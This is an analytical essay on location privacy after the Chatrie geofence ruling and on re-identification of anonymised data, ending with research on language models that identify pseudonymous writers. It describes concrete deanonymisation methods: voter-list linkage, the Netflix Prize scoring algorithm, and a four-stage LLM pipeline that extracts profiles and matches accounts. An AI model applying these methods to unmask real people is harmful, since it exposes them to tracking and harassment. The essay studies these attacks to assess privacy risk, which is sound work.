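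Google first gave the police an hour of records, without names, for 19 users. Officers chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of each user's movements, including those outside the circle. These records showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. Officers then chose three users, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area right after it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a concurrence that officers had initially asked for the further data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

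The government defended the warrant, but it mainly argued that the police hadn't needed one, because two hours of location data reveal too little for collecting them to count as a search. On 29 June 2026 the Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, which Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson joined. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result on other grounds.

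Kagan argued that even a short record can be harmful, because police can draw a geofence around a clinic, a gun show or a political rally and see who was there. She also argued that a search has never required a minimum amount of information. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the recordings in *Katz* lasted only 18 minutes.

Kagan's best argument is about hindsight. Gorsuch wondered why two hours of digital tracking should be a search when two hours of an officer following a car would not be. The officer would have had to follow Chatrie before anyone suspected him, whereas with Google's database, police could wait for a crime and then pick the two hours that mattered. For Kagan, the intrusion comes from the government's access to everyone's movements at any time. Being able to select a short period afterwards makes that access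 more useful to the police without limiting it.

The number of hours a request covers also doesn't show how much data it contains. Carpenter's phone company logged his position 101 times a day on average, so a week came to about 700 points. Location History collected about 720 a day. Each point was also far more precise. Google could place a phone to within about 20 metres, and Carpenter's sectors were between 260 and 8,200 times larger than a circle of that radius, so each Google point gives 8 to 13 more bits about where the phone was. These bits don't simply add up, because successive points overlap heavily, as when a phone on a desk gives the same reading all afternoon. Still, a seven-day limit would allow very different amounts of information depending on which company supplied the records.

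Kagan called the government's proposal a "grace period", and in footnote 9 she asked whether tracking would become a search after two hours, six hours or six days. If the limit were six hours, she asked, could an officer request the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and would state and federal investigations of the same crime each get six hours? Anyone could assemble the whole record from short requests, just as an adversary could collect the locations of unclassified missile silos a few at a time.

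Kerr had raised much the same questions against the mosaic theory, but Kagan drew the opposite conclusion from them. Kerr wanted courts to keep judging each step by itself, so that a series of lawful steps could never add up to a search. Kagan treated the first step as a search, which made it unnecessary to add the steps together. In a brief to the Court, Kerr (2026) had argued that obtaining Chatrie's records was probably not a search, in part because Chatrie lacked enough control over them.

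The government's lawyer weakened its case at oral argument by conceding that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would probably be a search. The lawyer pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home, but Kagan replied that officers can't know in advance what the data will show, so whether a request is a search can't depend on what they find. An input limit that depends on what the data reveal has the same problem, because it has to be applied before anyone has looked at them.

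### Alito on duration and Gorsuch on property

Alito dissented. His 2012 opinion in *Jones*, which Kagan joined, had distinguished short tracking from long. In his view, the police had wanted to know only whether Chatrie was near the credit union and where he went in the hour before and the hour after, which fell far short of the complete record of a person's life that had worried the Court in *Carpenter*. Alito agreed that time limits raise awkward questions, but he thought these followed from *Carpenter*, which drew a line at seven days. He also argued that Chatrie had volunteered the data by turning on an optional service, which brought the case under the third-party doctrine. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who said she had no quarrel with *Carpenter*, agreed with him that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in this data.

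Gorsuch would have abandoned the expectation-of-privacy test altogether. The Fourth Amendment protects people's "papers, and effects", and he considered Location History to be Chatrie's own property. Google's terms described it as the user's information, users could edit, export or delete it, and Virginia's computer-crime law classes computer data as property. On this approach, the amount of data collected doesn't matter, because a person owns a single page of their diary as much as the whole book. But the protection depends on contracts and state statutes, and it probably would not cover a photograph of a passing car taken by someone else's camera.

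Alito answered Gorsuch by distinguishing the record from the fact. Google had searched its files and given police a spreadsheet summarising where people had been. Alito wrote that even if Chatrie owned the files, he did not own historical facts about his movements. This seems right about facts in general, and it shows a weakness in relying on property. Owning a record gives a person some control over that copy, but other people's records may contain the same fact.

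### How much of the mosaic theory is left

The law firm commentary *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, from Stevens & Lee, suggests the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. Courts had struggled to decide whether, say, two days of data amounted to a search, and now two hours are enough. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* instead describes the ruling as a "modest and incremental" extension of *Carpenter* that removes a time limit and leaves many other questions open. Kerr considered the ruling surprising and expansive. He said in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

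For phone location, the first reading looks correct, because judges no longer need to add up how much data police took. But Kagan still relied on aggregation to justify the rule, looking instead at how much data police can choose from. She reasoned that collecting two hours of data was a search because the data came from a database that held everyone's movements over a long period.

Her argument is less helpful when police build up a record from observations that are each lawful. In Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026), the law professor Matthew Tokson agrees that duration shouldn't matter for stored data, but thinks the Court was wrong to dismiss duration more generally. An officer can lawfully photograph a house from the pavement, but watching it for months with a hidden camera on a utility pole may be a search, and the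 only difference is how long the observation lasts.

Automated number-plate readers raise the same problem on a larger scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), written shortly before *Chatrie*, found that federal courts had generally rejected challenges to them, often because drivers display their plates in plain view. One judge wondered whether linking the images to a larger network, or enhancing them with AI, would change the answer. The judge wrote that such surveillance could become too intrusive at some point, "But when?" An appeals court that approved a pole camera likewise did not decide whether combining one with facial recognition or automated tracking would be lawful. Another appeals court had already held that police in Baltimore needed a warrant to record much of the city from the air for 12 hours a day. Judges in these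 cases still have to decide when surveillance becomes extensive enough to count as a search.

### Protecting a category instead of a quantity

The reasoning in *Jones* and *Carpenter* relied on the quantity of data collected, while *Chatrie* protects a category of data regardless of quantity. People who write rules for other kinds of data face the same choice. A quantity limit allows small, harmless uses, but its author has to predict what a given amount of data will reveal to increasingly capable readers. A category limit doesn't require that prediction, and nobody can evade it by splitting a request into smaller ones. *The Mosaic Theory’s Two Steps*, a note on the *Texas Law Review*'s site, favours lines based on the nature of the information, partly because police can then know beforehand when they need a warrant.

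The drawback is that an observer can often infer the protected fact from another category of data. Card payments can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, as Justice Anthony Kennedy pointed out in his *Carpenter* dissent. The Court has not overruled its decision on bank records, so the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for phone location data showing a trip to the clinic but not for the bank's record of the payment. In terms of the earlier condition, the rule withholds the location data but leaves the rest of X available, along with everything the police already know. Alito listed purchase histories, web searches and payment logs as records that might reveal just as much.

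Courts may close some of these gaps. Privacy scholar Daniel Solove draws three limits on the third-party doctrine from *Chatrie*. The doctrine might no longer apply when records form an exhaustive chronicle of someone's life, when people can hardly avoid generating them, or when users regard the data as their own. Chatbot conversations could meet some of these conditions, but as of May 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal court that had decided the point. It found a 2025 warrant that ordered OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from one unusual prompt, about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*. A single prompt can be distinctive enough to identify a user, which is another reason to doubt limits based on the quantity of data.

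How well a warrant requirement protects people also depends on how well judges enforce it. In a study that Solove cites, judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications, and the median review took three minutes. The justices in *Chatrie* sent the question of whether the warrant in that case was valid back to the appeals court.

Google may have protected its users' location history more effectively by moving it, in July 2025, from its own servers to their devices. It no longer has a central database of that history to search, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for it. But as the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out, many other apps still collect location data. Its example is Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep the data.

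### Analysis of data already held

All three decisions govern how the state acquires data, and none limits what police may infer from data they hold lawfully, whether they got it through a warrant, from their own cameras or by buying it. Suppose a city has kept five years of number-plate images that its officers collected legally, and a new model can search them for every car that regularly parks near a particular mosque. The department hasn't acquired anything new, so on Scalia's reasoning in *Kyllo* the analysis alone is probably not a search, even though it may reveal far more than anyone could have learned when the cameras went up.

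Kerr had told supporters of the mosaic theory to settle this question, among others. If the harm comes from aggregation, it's odd to regulate police when they receive each piece of data and not when they combine the pieces. But regulating the combination would mean supervising what officers do with their own files, which courts have little practice in. The judge who asked about AI-enhanced plate readers was considering a step toward such supervision.

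### Where the comparison with AI safeguards breaks down

A warrant requirement and a filter on training data both limit inputs, but they have different aims. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the state, in order to limit its power over people. Google knew where Chatrie had been, and the ruling does not prevent Google from knowing it. A developer who removes papers on pathogens wants to keep a method from every user of the model, so the filter fails if even one user can get the model to infer the method.

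This also changes what counts as success. Police who respect *Chatrie* and deduce a suspect's whereabouts from bank records have complied with the rule, but even a perfectly applied filter has failed if the model reconstructs the deleted method from other papers.

Courts can sometimes also undo part of the damage by excluding evidence that police obtained illegally, along with other evidence that it led them to. In Chatrie's case, the excluded evidence might include a gun, nearly $100,000 in cash and a confession. He will probably still lose, because courts usually admit evidence when officers relied on a warrant in good faith, and Carpenter lost on similar grounds after his victory in the Supreme Court. But the remedy is possible because judges control what a jury hears, while nobody has comparable control over a person who has learned a dangerous method from a model.

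A warrant is also permission for a particular investigation, so an officer with a good reason can get data that others can't. Deleting a paper from a model's training data withholds it from every user, including a vaccine researcher who has a legitimate use for it. Controls on who may use a capable model resemble a warrant more closely, because someone can grant access case by case.

Finally, the category Kagan protected is easy to recognise. A record of where a phone was and when is location data, whatever anyone later infers from it. By contrast, whether a chemistry paper counts as hazardous depends on what a capable reader could do with it and the rest of the training data. A developer who filters by subject therefore has to decide how much related material to remove for each subject, which is the threshold question Kagan was able to avoid.

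## Re-identifying people in records stripped of names

A warrant rule limits who may obtain a record, but publishers who want outsiders to use their records have to protect people some other way, usually by deleting names. Since the 1990s, researchers have repeatedly re-identified people in such data by linking nameless records to the people they describe. In response, publishers deleted more information and lawmakers required more deletion. People still dispute how much deletion is enough and how many of the published attacks would work in practice.

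### The governor's hospital records

In the mid-1990s, the agency that insured Massachusetts state employees gave researchers hospital records without names. Governor William Weld assured the public that deleting identifiers had protected the patients. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where Weld lived. It listed the name, address, postcode, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. The hospital records also included postcode, birth date and sex, so she could match the two files on those three fields.

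According to the law professor Paul Ohm, six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney sent Weld's records, including diagnoses and prescriptions, to his office.

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, then estimated how many Americans the same three facts would single out. She divided the residents of each postcode in the 1990 census into age groups, and compared the size of each group with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For people aged 19 to 24, there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a postcode had 4,380 or fewer residents of that age, she counted all of them as likely to be unique; if it had more, she counted none. By this rule, 87% of the population was likely to be unique. The figure fell to 53% when she replaced the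 postcode with the town, and to 18% with the county.

The rule is crude. If 4,380 people were spread at random over 4,380 combinations, only about 37% would have a combination to themselves. The rule also misses some people in larger groups who are unique.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, made a finer estimate from census tables that count men and women separately for each year of age. If n people of the same sex and birth year live in a postcode, and births are spread evenly over the year, the chance that none of the others shares a given person's birthday is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. Golle estimated that sex, birth date and postcode together were unique to 63% of people in 2000 and 61% in 1990. He could not explain the gap with Sweeney's 87%, but suspected that it came partly from how the 1990 census tabulated postcodes. Sweeney's counting rule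 probably explains much of the gap too.

Golle's lower figure still covers most Americans. The risk of re-identification rises quickly after age 50, which matters for hospital data because older people are in hospital more often.

### What the voter list left out

In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012), the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones argued that the Weld case proved much less than people thought. Cambridge had about 99,000 residents, and the voter list covered only 55% of them. Anyone missing from the list was safe from this attack. Their absence also protected people on the list, because a man who looked unique there might share his birth date with an unregistered neighbour. Barth-Jones estimated that about 29% of the city's residents were at any plausible risk, and then only if they were also in the hospital file.

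The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in Weld's postcode. By Golle's formula, the chance that none of the other 173 shared his birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or about 62%. Barth-Jones gave this as the chance that Sweeney had correctly identified Weld as the only man there with his date of birth. But the voter list had already shown that no other registered man shared it. If 35% of the 173 were unregistered, roughly the rate for adults across the city, only about 61 men could have shared his birthday without appearing on the list. The chance that none of them did is about 85%.

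Barth-Jones also noted that Weld was an unusually easy target. He had collapsed in public at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers had reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza. Anyone could have found his record from those reports without the voter list.

The newspaper coverage of Weld's hospital stay is a good reason not to treat his case as typical, but it doesn't strengthen the argument for deleting identifiers. The reports were auxiliary information too, and they would have led to his record even if the agency had deleted his birth date. Most patients don't make the news, but their relatives, colleagues and employers often know when they were in hospital and roughly why.

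Sweeney's team later put names to profiles in the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers share genetic and health data. According to Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, 579 of the 1,130 volunteers the team reviewed had given their postcode, birth date and sex. Using voter lists and other public records, the team named 241 of those 579, or 42%. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's laboratory, reports that 84% of the names were right, or 97% if nicknames count as matches.

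The team's precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was 84 to 97%. Its recall, the share of all true matches that it found, was about 35 to 40%. The low recall supports Barth-Jones, since the team could not name most of the volunteers. But the high precision suggests that people missing from the registers caused few false matches.

### The HIPAA list

The Weld case helped shape the privacy rule that US regulators issued under HIPAA, a 1996 health law. The rule offers two ways to de-identify a record. The first, called Safe Harbor, requires a hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and medical record numbers. *Informing the Public* (Barth-Jones, 2020) lists all 18. The hospital must also shorten most dates to the year and postcodes to their first three digits, and it must not actually know that the remaining data could identify someone. The second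 requires an expert to determine that the risk of identification is very small.

Safe Harbor works well against the attack that inspired it. Golle found that sex, five-digit postcode and year of birth singled out only 0.2% of Americans, compared with 63% when the full birth date replaced the year. Safe Harbor also shortens the postcode, which lowers the risk further.

Critics of re-identification research object that many of its targets had never met a de-identification standard. The genome volunteers in Sweeney's study, for example, had published their full birth dates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* called her work important but did not consider it an indictment of de-identification. In a 2011 review of published attacks, Khaled El Emam and colleagues found a high success rate overall. But most of the evidence came from small studies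 of data that did not meet existing standards, so it revealed little about how well those standards worked.

One reply is that published attacks are a poor sample of all attacks, because an insurer or a blackmailer who succeeded would keep it quiet. Another reply is that many datasets still fall short of the standard. *Risks to Patient Privacy*, which describes the re-identification of patients in hospital data from Maine and Vermont, notes that each state decides how to de-identify the data it shares. Most states follow only a version of Safe Harbor.

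Removing a fixed list of identifiers also leaves other columns untouched, and some of those can identify people. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (2018) reports that a program using demographic facts and some days of activity measurements could match 94.9% of adults in a US health survey to their records for other days. The survey data had already been stripped of protected health information. When age and sex were the only demographic facts, the program matched 32%. To name anyone this way, an observer would need a second set of activity data with names attached, such as a fitness-tracking company might hold.

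### k-anonymity and its limits

Sweeney used the term quasi-identifier for a combination of columns that can single someone out, such as postcode, birth date and sex. She and the computer scientist Pierangela Samarati proposed a more general safeguard, k-anonymity. The publisher deletes or coarsens values until every combination of quasi-identifier values in the table appears in at least k records. An observer who knows those facts about someone then finds at least k candidates.

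The table below uses six example records from Sweeney's paper. With full birth dates, every record is unique. Replacing each date with the year puts the records into three pairs, which makes the table 2-anonymous.

| Original birth date | Published birth year | Sex | Postcode | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 1965 | 1965 | M | 02141 | Short of breath |
| 14 February 1965 | 1965 | M | 02141 | Chest pain |
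| 23 October 1965 | 1965 | F | 02138 | Hypertension |
| 24 August 1965 | 1965 | F | 02138 | Hypertension |
| 7 November 1964 | 1964 | F | 02138 | Obesity |
| 1 December 1964 | 1964 | F | 02138 | Chest pain |

Suppose an observer knows that a woman born in 1965 and living in ZIP code 02138 is in the table. Two rows match her, and both list hypertension, so the observer learns her complaint without knowing which row is hers. The publisher can prevent this by requiring each group of matching rows to contain different complaints, as the rows for the two women born in 1964 do. But a colleague who sees that one of those women is thin will rule out obesity and conclude that she had chest pain. Either of the two men could also recognise his own complaint and learn the other's.

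A larger k makes such deductions harder, but the publisher still has to predict which facts an observer will know. That is manageable for a table with a few demographic columns, but much harder for a record of someone's purchases, searches or movements, where somebody might know any given entry.

### The Netflix Prize data

In October 2006, two months after AOL released its search logs, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better recommendation method. The company had removed all customer details except ratings and dates. It said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their records, because the data covered only a sample of customers and Netflix had altered some entries.

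Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much an observer would need to know to find a subscriber's record. Their method starts with a few films that the target has seen, along with approximate ratings and dates. It then works as follows:

1. For every film on the observer's list that a candidate record also contains, the program measures how closely the two entries agree. It adds e^(−r/1.5) for a rating difference of r stars and e^(−d/30) for a gap of d days, so a perfect match earns 2.
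2. The program multiplies that number by a weight, 1/log(m), where m is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.
3. It adds up the results to get a score for each candidate record.
4. It compares the best score with the second best. If the gap is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, the program declares a match. Otherwise it reports that it found none.

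The first step lets the method tolerate mistakes. If an observer is wrong about a film's rating by one star and its date by 14 days, the film still adds about 1.14 of a possible 2 points. The last step guards against naming the wrong person when the target's record isn't in the sample. When Narayanan and Shmatikov removed a target's record and ran the program again, it usually reported no match.

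Eight film ratings with dates accurate to within 14 days were enough to uniquely identify 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days identified 68%. Without dates, six correct ratings out of eight identified 84%, provided the films were outside the 500 most popular.

Netflix's sampling and alteration of its data gave subscribers little protection. Narayanan and Shmatikov found the records of two people they knew, and Netflix had altered at most one of the first person's 306 ratings and at most five of the second person's 229. Altering the data more heavily would have made it less useful for the Netflix Prize contest.

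k-anonymity would not have been practical either. Most subscribers had no close match anywhere in the data, even when Narayanan and Shmatikov compared only which films they had rated. To make records identical in groups, Netflix would have had to delete most of what made them useful. Differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau later used, doesn't require the publisher to guess which columns an observer knows.

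The 99% figure comes from tests that drew the observer's knowledge from the Netflix data itself, so it measures how distinctive the records were, not how many subscribers a stranger could name. For a more realistic test, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the data with public ratings by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), keeping the sample small because of the site's terms of service. They found two strong matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runner-up. For nearly all the other users, the gap was at most two standard deviations.

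The two matches could not be confirmed, though gaps that large are very unlikely to be chance. One match revealed strong opinions about political documentaries and religious films that the user had not posted on IMDb. Such a link also does lasting damage, because if the same person later opens an account under a new pseudonym and mentions a few of those films, an observer can trace the new account.

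### Four points on a map

Phone location records are similarly distinctive. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of records for 1.5 million phone users. Each entry gave the hour and the antenna the phone had connected to. Four randomly chosen entries were enough to single out 95% of the users.

Adding more people to a dataset makes each person only slightly harder to single out. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* applied the same measure to three months of records. Three points singled out 98% of people in a dataset of 100,000 and 93% in a dataset of a million. The figure varies between places. In data from Shenzhen, China, four points singled out nearly 75% of users, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*.

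De Montjoye's study showed only that four points match a single trace in the dataset. To name the person behind that trace, an observer needs to know where a named person was at four of the recorded times. Readers often mistake the percentages above for rates of identification. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, for example, describes de Montjoye's result as a way to "de-identify users with an accuracy of 95%".

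Observers can sometimes get that knowledge easily. The same review cites an estimate that people who knew users' home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of a network's users from their two most-visited antennas. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how, after New York released taxi records, people could track celebrities' journeys using paparazzi photographs that showed the cabs' identifying numbers. Whoever prepared the release probably never thought of those photographs as auxiliary information.

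### Estimating uniqueness from a sample

Publishers often release only a fraction of their records, partly so that nobody can be sure of a match. Suppose an insurer publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers, and an employer finds one that fits an employee. The insurer can reply that a record from one of the 99,000 customers left out might fit the employee just as well.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, showed how to estimate whether that reply is true. From the sample, their model learns how common each value is, such as a birth year or a marital status, and how strongly each pair of attributes is correlated. It combines these to estimate p, the probability that a random person has a given combination of attributes. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else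 shares that combination is

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that a match is correct is higher, because a guess between two people who fit is still right half the time. It equals

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np)

Under the model, there was a 58% chance that Weld was unique and a 77% chance that Sweeney had found the right man. These figures don't account for what the voter list had ruled out, so they are probably too low. If the records had also shown that he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

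Rocher and colleagues tested the model on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data, where they could count how many people were really unique. They trained it on 1% samples, and of the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique, an average of 6.7% were not. This is strong evidence against the claim that sampling always gives people plausible deniability. An observer can estimate the odds that a particular person is unique, and for many people those odds are high even if the average person in the dataset is well hidden.

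According to the abstract, 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. This is the study's best-known number, but the body of the paper reports it for people in Massachusetts. The calculation also assumes that the observer knows all 15 facts and that they match the record exactly, while real files contain old addresses and typing errors, as Barth-Jones stressed. However, companies do hold that many facts about people. Rocher and colleagues mention that the data broker Experian sold access to a de-identified dataset with 248 attributes for each of 120 million US households.

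### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, but not anonymous data. Recital 26 distinguishes the two by the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, rather than by a list like HIPAA's. Relevant factors include cost, time, the available technology and how technology is developing.

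This leaves open whose means count. *EDPS v SRB* concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that had dealt with the failure, collected the comments and sent some to the consultancy Deloitte. The Board had replaced the names with random codes, and datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that only the Board could link the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the Board should have told the commenters about Deloitte.

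In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who receives them. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The same file can therefore be personal data for the Single Resolution Board, which sent coded data to Deloitte, and anonymous for a recipient. The Board still lost on the duty to inform people. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) explains that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data, regardless of whether Deloitte could later identify anyone.

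The Court's approach makes sense as an account of risk, since recipients hold different auxiliary information. But it makes a file's legal status harder to determine, because a recipient may buy more data, merge with another company or pass the file on. A language model might also identify the commenters by matching their comments to other things they have written.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that data would not necessarily be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". In October 2026 the member states agreed in the Council of the EU to keep the existing definition and add wording on pseudonymised data, White reported in *EU member states finalize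 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, which it must do before the institutions can negotiate a final text. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of articles on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still listed the changes as planned.

### When identification gets cheaper

Whichever wording the EU adopts, the results of a test based on cost and available technology will change as tools improve. In 1997, checking that no other man in Weld's postcode shared his birth date would have meant tracking down men of about 50 among some 35,000 residents, which Barth-Jones reasonably called "wearisome and time-consuming". The profiling agent that Paleka and colleagues built does similar research far more cheaply.

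Suppose a company holds 10,000 coded records and would need that much research to identify each person. Human investigators, at $284 a case, would cost about $2.8 million, which the company could plausibly say nobody would spend. The agent, at $16 a case, would cost $160,000, which a large advertiser might well pay. The comparison is rough because the agent was given a name, while the company would have to find one, but the legal argument still depends on the price.

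Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor, a hospital can confirm that it has complied by checking its files against a list of 18 identifiers. But the list stays the same while programs get better at identifying people from the columns it leaves in. HIPAA's expert determination route can at least take new tools into account each time a hospital releases data.

The European test is better suited to changing technology, but it requires more foresight from publishers. Someone who releases a file permanently has to consider how easy re-identification will become for as long as copies exist. Bellovin and colleagues similarly wanted courts to allow for future programs when setting limits on location data. Recipients also have to keep reassessing the records they hold. A company that received coded records in 2025 could buy a better model by 2028 and find that the records have become personal data, with all the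 duties that brings.

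## Language models that identify people from what they write

The attacks on hospital records and film ratings worked on tables, whose columns of dates and postcodes a program could compare. Forum posts, interviews and chat logs have no columns to compare or delete. Identifying their authors used to require someone to read the text and follow up its clues, which was rarely worth the effort. Language models can now do this work for a few dollars per person.

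### From a hook turn to Melbourne

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested what language models could infer from comments on Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms. In their opening example, a commuter complains about a "nasty intersection" and "waiting for a hook turn". A driver making a hook turn pulls over to the left and waits for the lights to change before turning right. Few cities use the manoeuvre, but it is common in central Melbourne. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, inferred the city from this detail.

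*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a longer version of the comment. The writer is also annoyed at the price of "34d", a bra size, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The series began in 1990, so a viewer who was 12 to 17 then would have been 45 to 50 in 2023. The writer is therefore probably a woman of about that age in Melbourne.

Melbourne has about five million people. If half are women and ages are spread evenly over 80 years, about 190,000 women fit the three remarks. That reduction from eight billion people amounts to about 15 bits of information. Singling her out would take another 17 or 18 bits, which a long comment history could easily provide.

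Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess eight personal attributes. Its first guess was right 85% of the time overall, including 86% for location, 78% for age and 62% for income. A guess counted as right if it agreed with human labellers, who had read the same comments and could also see which forums they came from and search the web. GPT-4 therefore nearly matched careful readers, but nobody checked the answers with the users. The model was about 240 times faster than the labellers, at a hundredth of the cost.

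Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial tool that masked every place, age, date and organisation it detected. GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right. Masking worked best on facts that users had stated outright, lowering accuracy by 41 percentage points, but lowered it by only 8 points on the facts that labellers had found hardest to infer. The tool wouldn't mask a clue like "hook turn", because it isn't a place name.

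### From a profile to a name

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues tested whether models could go beyond inferring a writer's attributes and identify the writer. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and personal links. An agent then searched the web for the person each summary described.

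The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly (67% recall at 90% precision), and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. It identified 13 of 25 academics, at 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had posted on a careers forum, at 90% precision. After Lermen and colleagues removed direct identifiers from the careers posts, many of the remaining comments were about software in general and mentioned no employer or project that the agent could search for.

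All these people had published their names somewhere, so they probably took less care than someone with a reason to hide. The summaries also kept employers, cities and the names of colleagues. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are easier to identify than typical ones. A fairer test would need people who are really hiding, but the researchers would then be exposing them and couldn't check the answers.

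### Matching accounts in bulk

The agent investigates one person at a time. Lermen and colleagues also built a method for an attacker who holds two large sets of accounts and wants to know which belong to the same people. It has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model turns each person's posts into a summary of facts, such as a job, a city or an unusual hobby.
2. **Search.** A program compares the summaries and shortlists the most similar candidates for each person.
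3. **Reason.** A model reads the shortlist and picks the candidate who fits best, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The method scores its confidence in each match, and the attacker discards those below a chosen threshold.

The Netflix attack had much the same structure, except that its data needed no extraction and a formula did the matching.

The main test was to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, the full method found 45.1% of the matches. Without the reasoning stage it found 4.4%, and an adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

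The reasoning stage matters because a similarity search can confuse people who resemble each other. Two database engineers in the same city may have nearly identical summaries, but a reader can notice that one graduated ten years before the other. The comparison with the Netflix method is not entirely fair, because that method needs a table. Lermen and colleagues therefore reduced each person to a list of 332 possible attributes, such as programming languages and employers, which discarded most of what people had written.

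A larger pool of candidates gave people only a little more protection, as it did with phone location records. At 90% precision, the method found 68% of matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would find about 45% among a million.

How much people write matters more. In a harder test, the method was given only the film opinions of 9,781 Reddit users and had to match each user's posts in the main film forum with their posts in smaller ones. It found 2.8% of the matches at 99% precision. Nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both places, but among those who had mentioned ten or more in both, it found 17% of the matches.

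Opening a new account does not reliably prevent a person's old and new posts from being linked. Lermen and colleagues also split 5,000 Reddit users' histories into two periods with a year's gap between them. The method linked a third of the users across the gap at 99% precision.

### False matches when real ones are rare

In those tests, every account the method tried to match had a true counterpart among the candidates. Most accounts an attacker might try would not. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

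precision = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a true match. The method matches a share t of those accounts to the right person and a share m to the wrong person. It also matches a share f of the accounts that have no true match.

Suppose a company wants to know which of 10,000 pseudonymous accounts belong to its employees. Let t be 45%, m 0.4% and f 0.5%, which are invented but plausible rates. If every account belonged to an employee, the method would make 4,500 correct matches and 40 wrong ones, for a precision of 99%. If only 100 did, it would match 45 of them correctly, but the other 9,900 accounts would produce about 50 false matches, and precision would fall to 47%. If only ten did, there would be four or five correct matches and still about 50 false ones, so an employer who relied on the 99% figure would mostly accuse the wrong people.

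An attacker can respond by raising the confidence threshold. Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, their method would find at least 9% of those matches at 90% precision. By their own formula, this requires a false-match rate of about one in a million. But they tested only about 5,000 accounts without a match, and one false match among those would have cut the precision to about 4%. The claim must therefore rest on seeing no false matches, and zero in 5,000 is consistent with a true rate as high as six in 10,000. The 9% figure is best treated as an optimistic extrapolation.

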